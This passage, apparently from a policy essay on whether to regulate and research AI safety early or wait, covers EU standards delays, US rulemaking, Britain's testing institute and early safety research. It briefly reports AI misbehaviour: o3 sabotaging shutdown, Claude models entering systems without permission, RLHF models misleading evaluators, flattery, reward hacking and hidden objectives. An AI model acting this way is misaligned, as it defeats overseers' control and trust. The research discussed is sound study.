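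The European Commission started work on the standards before the law passed. It had involved the European standards bodies since April 2021, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas it asked them to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

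The formal request for standards to support the EU's AI Act came on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025 (Skadden, *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). In August 2024 the standards committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, expected to finish by the end of 2025 (Brandstätter, *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*, 2024). By April 2025 the two standards bodies had told Kroet (2025) that the work would probably run into 2026. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, and in October 2025 the target became the last quarter of 2026.

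In the committee's first 29 months of work, its expected finish date moved back by about 20 months, so every three months of work brought it only about one month closer to finishing.

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee's secretariat, gives several reasons for the slow drafting. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, members had to reach consensus, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries arguing over working methods, participation and governance. Wide participation was supposed to make the standards better and more legitimate, but it also slowed the work.

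CEN and CENELEC eventually took shortcuts. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next edition.

The first standard, on how companies manage quality, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it "a significant milestone"). That was almost 38 months after the request, though the Commission had allowed only 23. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

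The risk management standard was further behind, with CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) still a draft for consultation in May 2026. The quality standard took roughly eight months to go from consultation to adoption, and another three to gain legal effect. At that pace, companies could rely on the risk management standard from spring 2027, little more than half a year before the first high-risk duties begin.

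### Was the law too early?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The change took eight months to become law, which is quick by European standards. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day it entered into force, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators said the delay was needed mostly because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Opponents of early regulation can cite the delay as proof that the EU legislated too soon, but legislators did not argue that high-risk AI had turned out to be harmless or that the duties were unnecessary.

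European standards are often late for much older technologies as well. Smith points to medical devices, radio equipment and cement, where revising one standard has taken more than a decade. Cement was already well understood, so regulating too early can't explain that delay.

There is also evidence that parts of the law were premature. Smith writes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. A committee cannot standardize a best practice that nobody knows yet, and starting later would have given researchers more time to find one. Legislators also used the amendment to correct problems in the law. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the original risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, and they softened a requirement to train staff about AI, which had burdened small companies. They also banned AI systems that make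 sexual images of people without their consent, a harm the original law had not addressed.

These corrections support Casper and colleagues' concession that limited knowledge can justify postponing some restrictions, but they are a weaker argument for postponing the whole law. If the Commission had proposed the law three years later and every step had taken as long as it did, the first high-risk duties would begin in December 2030. Better knowledge might have saved some of that time, but starting later would not have helped 27 governments agree faster or national authorities hire staff.

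The EU's clearer mistake was to set a date for the duties before it knew when companies would have the tools to meet them. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that gambled on a delay were right. The Commission proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. They had a reasonable case, since companies have experts on the standards committee and a flexible date could reward them for working slowly. A fixed date is also easier to plan for, as long as legislators do not move it again.

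### Federal rules in the United States

In the United States, a law often requires an agency to write detailed rules, which is another long process after the law passes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has measured how long this rulemaking takes. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises another estimate, from a study by the campaign group Public Citizen.

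| Rules studied | Typical time | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 significant rules from four agencies, 2006–2008 | Average just over 4 years | About 1 to nearly 14 years |
| Rules with large economic effects | About 2.5 years | Almost 4 years at the environmental agency |
| 76 significant aviation rules, 1995–2000 | Median 2.5 years | |
| Workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | Average more than 7 years | 15 months to 19 years |

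The studies measure rulemaking time from different starting points. Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda, whereas GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) used the agencies' own estimates of when they began work. For most of the 16 rules GAO examined, writing the proposal took at least as long as turning it into a final rule. GAO warns that its small sample does not represent all agencies or all rules.

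How long a rule takes depends heavily on the kind of agency writing it. In GAO's sample, four rules from the financial markets regulator took just over a year on average, four transport rules just over three years, four environmental rules five and a half years, and four food and drug rules seven years. The fastest rule, on reporting by mutual funds, took slightly over a year, about half of it after the proposal was published. Completing a reporting rule for AI companies in six months would therefore be unusually fast unless someone had already drafted it.

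Difficult subjects, repeated reviews and changes in an agency's priorities all added time. GAO did not find that a rule's size explained most of the delay. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* found that the aviation regulator began work within six months on about 60% of the rules Congress ordered, but did not start a quarter of them for at least five years.

The threat of a lawsuit slows agencies before anyone sues. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) lists strict review by judges among the causes of delay at the workplace safety agency, which has to gather enough evidence to defend each standard in court. The agency began work on a rule about silica dust, which scars the lungs, in 1997 and issued it in 2016, although doctors had known about the danger for generations.

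An agency without the right expertise might take longer with AI than these averages, and one that only had to collect reports might take less time. But if Congress waited for a clear warning, then immediately passed a law and left the details to an agency working at the average pace GAO found, the agency would issue the rules four years after the warning.

### A testing institute in thirteen months

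Britain built its main AI oversight body much faster. On 24 April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, when the department responsible had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The institute recruited from universities and AI companies, and offered salaries of up to £145,000, high for the civil service but low for the field. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff. That month it published its first results, from tests of five publicly available models. All five gave harmful answers when testers used simple tricks to get round their safeguards. The institute had also released its testing software.

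The government went from an announcement to published tests in thirteen months. Testing models before their release took longer because the institute depended on companies for access. In November 2024, nineteen months after the announcement, the institute and its American counterpart published their joint pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.

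The institute got started quickly largely because it did not need a new law. A British department can spend money and hire people within its existing budget and powers. Without a new law, however, the institute could not force a company to hand over a model or fix a problem. A regulator with such powers would have needed legislation, and probably appeals procedures and more lawyers.

Useful expertise also takes longer than thirteen months to build. An institute in its fourth year built the simulated company network that OpenAI's models broke into in December 2026. Researchers had been able to compare several generations of models on the institute's tests. A government that had started hiring in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, would have had no earlier results to compare by December and might only just have assembled a team.

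### Disasters and the bills that were waiting

Older laws help show whether preparation or disaster gets governments to act. In most of the cases below, people had worked on the problem for years before a shock brought them enough support to get a law passed.

| Law or treaty | Work began | Shock | Passed or agreed | Time from first work | Time from shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food and drug law | 1879 | *The Jungle*, February 1906 | June 1906 | 27 years | 4 months |
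| US proof that drugs are safe | June 1933 | Deaths from a medicine, autumn 1937 | June 1938 | 5 years | 8 months |
| US proof that drugs work | December 1959 | Thalidomide, July 1962 | October 1962 | Under 3 years | 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | June 1974 | Ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | 13 years | 28 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1946 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | July 1968 | 22 years | Almost 6 years |

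American drug laws passed after scandals. Members of Congress had proposed more than a hundred food and drug bills before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of meatpacking. The 1906 law that followed banned false labels but let companies sell medicines without testing them. In 1937 a company dissolved a drug in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A stronger bill, stuck in Congress since 1933, passed within a year of the deaths.

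The 1938 law later helped prevent a much worse disaster. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, so Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, could keep thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects elsewhere. When newspapers reported her story in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill in Congress, and a stronger version became law three months later. In both 1938 and 1962, Congress had enough votes to pass a law because of a disaster, but it could act quickly because much of the law had already been written.

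Preparation played a larger part in protecting the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it, and the United States banned most uses of them in aerosols four years later. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole over Antarctica. The discovery increased the pressure to limit the gases, but negotiators agreed on limits before scientists had settled what was causing the hole.

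Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging example. In 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, five countries had tested weapons, but the treaty could assign inspections to an agency that already had inspectors. The delay came from rivalry between states, which neither an early proposal nor a shocking disaster overcame.

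All of these efforts ended in a law or treaty, so they make early work look more useful than it usually is. Legislators also draft many bills for dangers that never arrive, and few people remember those bills. But the cases are evidence against the simple version of the argument for deferral, that people can wait for a disaster and then start preparing, because most of the quick responses came from people who had started before the disaster.

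### When governments act in weeks

Dean Ball cited the pandemic as evidence that governments move fast in a crisis, and the figures support him. American agencies normally issue two to ten major rules a year without first asking for public comment, but in 2020 they issued 45. In all, they issued 55 such rules in response to Covid-19, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

For 41 of the 55, agencies relied at least partly on an exception for urgent cases that has been law since 1946. Congress also created new powers quickly. On 27 March 2020 it told the Small Business Administration to set up a huge loan programme without the usual consultation, and banks began taking applications a week later. The agency relied only on the new laws for 14 of the programme's 30 rules. Governments therefore don't always need the right legal power in advance. But this agency had been guaranteeing bank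 loans to small businesses for decades, so it already had staff, forms and a network of lenders.

Agencies took less care over the rules because they were rushing. They published estimates of the economic effects for 33% of the Covid rules, compared with 93% of similar rules before the emergency. The loan agency's inspector general later estimated that $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent. The rush may have been justified to keep businesses alive, but rushed rules for AI could fail in ways that are harder to fix.

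Vaccine authorisation depended even more on earlier work. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. They used an emergency power that Congress had created in 2004, and their reviewers knew how to judge a drug trial because laws passed in 1938 and 1962 had made that their job. Officials had no such experience with AI models when they used existing export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

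An old emergency power may also not cover a new emergency. The workplace safety agency can issue temporary standards without the usual procedure, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, according to BuildingGreen. In November 2021 it used this power to order large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the order ten weeks later because Congress had given the agency authority over workplace dangers, not public health in general.

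## Whether safety research done early proves useful

Researchers can't schedule discoveries, so the case for starting early is stronger for research than for laws, provided early research is useful. In the worked example on acting or waiting, early work had to prevent at least 70% of the harm to do as well as waiting, even when the chance of a long enough warning was only 50%.

Andrew Ng doubted that early work could do much. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means unfriendly AI) discusses his remark about AI turning evil: "I don't know how to productively work on that". A commenter replied, much as Russell later did, that people can't count on having enough time. But starting early helps researchers little if they don't know where to begin.

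Ben Garfinkel (2018) made a related objection in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a conference in London. He agreed that AI would probably change the world enormously, but pointed out that an important technology doesn't necessarily give anyone the chance to have a lasting good influence on events. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well could probably have done very little about it.

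Garfinkel also thought that most writing on catastrophic AI accidents was outdated. Much of it predated the rise of deep learning (training large neural networks on data) and imagined people building a very capable machine and then giving it a goal. In practice, developers shape a system's behaviour with feedback while it is becoming capable. He still favoured more work on safety, partly because by his count fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's very long-term risks.

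### When an hour of work is worth most

In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He starts with a reason to wait, which is that people see distant dangers poorly. He calls this nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other people would have done the same work anyway.

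But some kinds of work are more useful when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner prevents more wasted effort. Early training is useful for longer, and an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research may also have to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

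Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. Even on those figures, early research can be worthwhile for its side effects, which Ord allowed for. Early results can show whether a danger is real, give a subject academic standing and help it raise money. If an hour of early research is worth six minutes of later research, it makes up the difference by attracting another 54 minutes of work from someone else.

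Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on groundwork and concentrating on specific research after that. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. That decade ended in 2024, so his argument for delay largely no longer applies. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people can plan for that uncertainty without waiting for it to be resolved.

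### Leaving the work to AI

A newer argument for waiting is that AI will soon do safety research more efficiently than people can. If AI makes a researcher ten times as productive five years from now, a year of work today will achieve about as much as five weeks of work then. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea in July 2023, when it set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Even that plan needed a lot of human research first, because people had to work out how to check the automated researcher's work.

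In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a future in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of progress happens in a decade. They think that some work can wait until superintelligence can help, but that many problems will arrive, or become much harder to solve, before then. They are answering a sceptic who might say that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims conflict with people's, would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

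| Problem | Can it wait for AI's help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Mostly | AI may soon make today's efforts look tiny |
| Controlling nanotechnology | Mostly, though some people should learn the subject | It will probably come late |
| People using AI to seize power | No | Weaker AI could be enough, and the winners would then control the stronger AI |
| New treaties and institutions | No | Negotiations take years, even with AI's help |
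| Promises between rivals to share power | No | Whoever wins has no reason to share |
| Rules for settling space | No | Countries may soon make agreements that last for decades |

Even the sceptic in their paper makes an exception for alignment, the research people most often propose handing over to AI. Anyone who does so needs a way to know that the AI is not slanting the results. If an AI could be trusted completely with alignment research, much of the alignment problem would already be solved.

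AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If AI doubles the speed of both safety research and AI development, safety researchers will get twice as much done by any given date, but no more than before by the time AI reaches a given level of ability. The argument for waiting holds only if AI speeds up safety research more than AI development, or if companies slow development and use AI for safety research in the meantime.

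### Learning from human preferences

The best-known success of early safety research began two years after Ng's remark. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind looked for a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write down exactly. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A program then learned to give each clip a score that fitted people's choices. If two clips have total scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

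eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If one clip scores one point higher than another, a person should prefer it about 73% of the time. The system being trained then practised whatever earned high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

This partly answers Ng. Christiano's team could study the problem without the AI of the 2020s, using simulated robots and old video games. The method didn't depend on the kind of system being trained, so OpenAI's researchers could apply it to written summaries by 2020 and to general instructions by January 2022. In comparisons, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had not had the training. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same approach, less than five and a half years after Christiano's team had used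 it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The method solved a real problem. Chatbots usually understand what people mean, even when the request is vague, and the old scenario of a machine causing disaster by taking an order literally now seems less likely. Garfinkel suspected as much in 2018, noting that machines could already learn to recognise faces, which nobody can define precisely either. He saw no clear reason why human preferences should be much harder to learn.

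But this training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, and the 2017 team had already seen a simulated robot exploit that. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After a model was trained this way, people given a few minutes to check its answers were more likely to accept wrong ones, by 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 on a programming test. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

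Training of this kind also hasn't made models safe when they act on their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported. In all four, testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This willingness closely resembles the problem Russell describes, in which a system pursues its goal at the expense of everything the goal leaves out.

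It is hard to say how much credit the early start deserves. Companies wanted obedient chatbots and would probably have found a similar method within a few years, so the 2017 work may have sped up its arrival by less than one would infer from the dates. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he still supported the research, but warned against treating progress with this method as progress on alignment in general.

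### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, which matters for safety because a model's answers may not reveal its aims. One line of this work goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a network that classified photographs. They found that some of its neurons, the small units that do its calculations, responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Others were harder to interpret, such as one that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

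If most neurons mix unrelated concepts, studying them one at a time won't explain much. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. It describes the network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. In 2023 they used it to separate the activity of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. In 2024 they extracted millions of features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

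Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the technique more seriously in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Sparse autoencoders were one of several methods that helped, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of access than for the value of the technique. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported the same month that much simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests, and they moved their effort away from sparse autoencoders.

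The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the assumption that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. If that proved wrong for large language models, some work on separating neurons into features would have been unnecessary, which is the kind of waste Ord had in mind. But researchers could hardly find that out without years of studying networks' internals, and a field that started only in 2026 would have no trained people or tools ready for models like Claude.

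### Work that did not carry over

Other early research was less useful to the people who came later. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped. They imagined a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings less reward, which its owner did not intend to teach it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods are unaffected by the interruptions in the long run and that others need only a small change to achieve this.

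The proof is still correct, but it applies to machines that learn about interruptions only by experiencing them. Modern language models are different because they have read about shutdowns in their training text and can reason about a new one before it happens. In May 2025 the research group Palisade told several models that they might be shut down in the middle of a set of maths problems and should allow it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown anyway in 7 runs out of 100, so the problem the researchers picked in 2016 turned out to be real.

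The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had a similar experience on a larger scale. It spent years studying the mathematics of ideal reasoners, including how a machine could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Developers of today's models use almost none of these results. In 2020 the institute said that its main research push since 2017 had made too little progress, and in early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

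These cases suggest that early descriptions of problems stay useful longer than early solutions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Garfinkel praised as more recognisable to AI researchers than the older writing, listed "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Developers still struggle with it ten years later. Preference learning, the main exception among the solutions, began as an experiment on working systems, while the institute's mathematics began with an ideal machine that nobody had built. This difference fits Ng's objection fairly well, if "productive" work means work that someone can test.

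A handful of famous projects can't show what share of early research is useful, because people remember the successes and only a few conspicuous failures. They also don't show that any early project comes close to preventing 70% of the harm from advanced AI. Preference learning made ordinary use much safer, but nobody has measured its effect on the worst dangers.

### Twenty person-years, then 123 libraries

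Formal verification is the strongest evidence for waiting. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, which testing can't do because nobody can try every input. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. A Russian technology news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), put the proofs at about 180 million lines. The researchers converted existing test programs into precise specifications,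 and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make them crash through a memory error. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

At 20 person-years each, 123 proofs would have taken almost 2,500 person-years. That comparison overstates how much work Claude saved, because the seL4 team proved that the code does everything it should, which is much harder than ruling out one kind of crash. Still, anyone planning in 2020 to verify these libraries by hand would have done better to wait.

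But the people who built seL4 were right not to wait. They have had a verified system since 2009, and about nine of the 20 person-years they spent went into methods and tools that others could reuse. Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, a proof checker that grew out of a French project begun in 1984. AI made proofs easy to write only after people had spent decades working out how a computer could check them. This is a good example of the sequential research that Ord was unsure about.

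This work also differs from judging a model's aims because its results can be checked. Rocq accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it doesn't matter whether the author is honest, careless or trying to cheat. No such checker exists for the statement "this model will not deceive its developers". Nobody can write that statement precisely enough to prove it, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. If an AI system reports that its successor is trustworthy, people have to judge the report with the same imperfect methods they would use on the successor itself.

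Some safety research falls in between. Marks and colleagues knew which secret aim they had planted, so they could tell for certain whether a team had found it. AI could run thousands of experiments like that, with the results marked automatically. But more of these experiments won't settle whether methods that find planted aims also find aims that arise by accident, because nobody knows for certain what the accidental aims are.

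The verified libraries have a milder version of the same weakness. The proofs rule out a certain kind of crash, but a library without those crashes can still do other things its users would hate, so people still have to decide what is worth proving.

### When safety depends on weakness

METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment gives an idea of how far safety research has got. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far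 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief, and METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological dangers.

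Today's low risk is a poor reason to put off research on alignment and safeguards, because that low risk depends on limits to what models can do, which companies are working hard to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If a later model is 80% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 4%. To bring it back to 0.1%, researchers would have to improve alignment and safeguards enough to cut the risk by a factor of forty.

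That limitation is also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it still chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. By November, METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR still judged the risk of catastrophe low. But if a company can learn months later that it may have crossed a warning threshold, it can't rely on that threshold to decide when to start safety research.

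### The climber and the chalk

Philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could make matters worse. They compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she gets the chalk four feet up, her better grip will let her climb higher, and the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, if a serious AI failure is certain, and failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, then safety work that postpones the first failure also makes it worse. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

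Cappelen and colleagues say that AI which seems safe will attract money and so speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. Preference learning is probably the best real example of this, although they don't discuss it in these terms. It made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the sales helped pay for stronger models.

Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to avert failure by improving faster than the danger grows. They argue that fallible people have to write the safety code and enforce the rules, and that near-perfect control is far harder to achieve than destruction, much as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, falling behind briefly could be enough for a disaster.

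How much this matters depends on whether today's safety work carries over to stronger systems. Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of harm and a failure in five years would do 100. If safety work only delays the failure, it raises the harm from 10 to 100. If it also cuts the chance of the later failure to 5%, the expected harm falls to 5, and the work was worth doing. The break-even point is a 10% chance of later failure. Orseau and Armstrong's proof would not reduce the chance that far, and preference learning alone probably wouldn't either.

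The example also assumes that an early disaster would prevent a later one. A climber who falls at four feet stops climbing, but AI companies might continue after a disaster with the same models and knowledge. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, pesticide production continued. If AI development continued in the same way, skipping safety work would mean suffering the early disaster and then facing the later one as well. Cappelen and colleagues reply to a version of this objection that their reasoning applies again to every new climb. That is true only if each disaster sends AI development back to its starting point, as a fall sends a climber back to the ground.

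Another response is to limit the damage an AI failure can do. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, can be valuable, but doubt that any would be enough against the worst failures. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage, and that their argument has less force against those.

They offer the argument partly as a puzzle, and it gives little support for delaying regulation. If it is right, they suggest, governments might ban some AI research or restrict hardware. It also doesn't apply to all safety research. Tests of dangerous abilities and methods for finding hidden aims can give developers reason to stop work on a model, rather than help them continue, but this is useful only if developers act on the findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic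 has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

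## Rules written before the evidence is complete

In the worked example on acting or waiting, a cheap preliminary step had the lowest expected cost. Several real policies are meant to be steps of this kind. Some require companies to report what they know, some set a response in advance that applies only if a danger appears, and some expire unless legislators renew them. Most cost fairly little if the danger never comes. How much they help if it does come depends on details such as which accidents a company must report and who decides that a model has become dangerous.

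### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues give the fullest list of evidence-seeking rules. Nine of their 15 goals would require developers to document their work. Developers would register their frontier models, describe each model and its intended uses, assess its risks, have an outsider assess them too, explain how they will reduce them, and monitor the model after release. They would also document their security, computing power and plans for shutting a model down. The other six goals are a government institute, public access to these documents with sensitive parts removed, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports, and letting courts compare one company's safety records with its competitors'.

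Courts could also compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals. If someone sued a company over an accident, a judge could see whether it had skipped a test that its rivals all ran. Each company would then have a reason to match the most careful one, and officials would not need to know in advance which precautions work. This approach fails if all the companies are equally careless.

Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. The table counts their ratings.

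| Jurisdiction | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

None of the seven let courts compare safety records, and none fully required outside risk assessments. But the number of rules a country has is a poor guide to how much it learns about AI. Britain met one of the 15 goals, by having an institute, which has since produced some of the best public evidence on AI's hacking ability.

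If the danger never comes, the loss is mostly staff time. Casper and colleagues point out that the leading developers had already promised even the most burdensome measures on the list. That limits the extra work, but it also means that a legal duty adds little unless somebody checks what the developers do.

### The California report

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. They responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani had also led the 2024 article that called for strong evidence before any drastic policy. The 2025 report supports no particular bill, but it argues that policymakers can use evidence other than observed harm, including simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which people try to make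 a system misbehave. For example, it argues that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

The principle is sound, but it is easier to apply to bombs than to AI, because physicists had a good theory of what a bomb would do and nobody has a comparable theory that predicts what a model will do outside the test. The group gives no rule for how much weight to give a worrying simulation. It mostly recommends measures that need little certainty, such as disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and says governments should make early choices carefully because they are hard to undo.

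SB 53 adopted part of this advice three months later. In July 2025 the bill still required annual outside audits, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not. The bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a later Assembly analysis. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

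### What SB 53 has produced

In early December 2026 there was still no official count of the incidents that companies had reported under SB 53. The first annual report from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot count the incidents themselves. It also exempted companies' assessments of the risk from models they use internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of those assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

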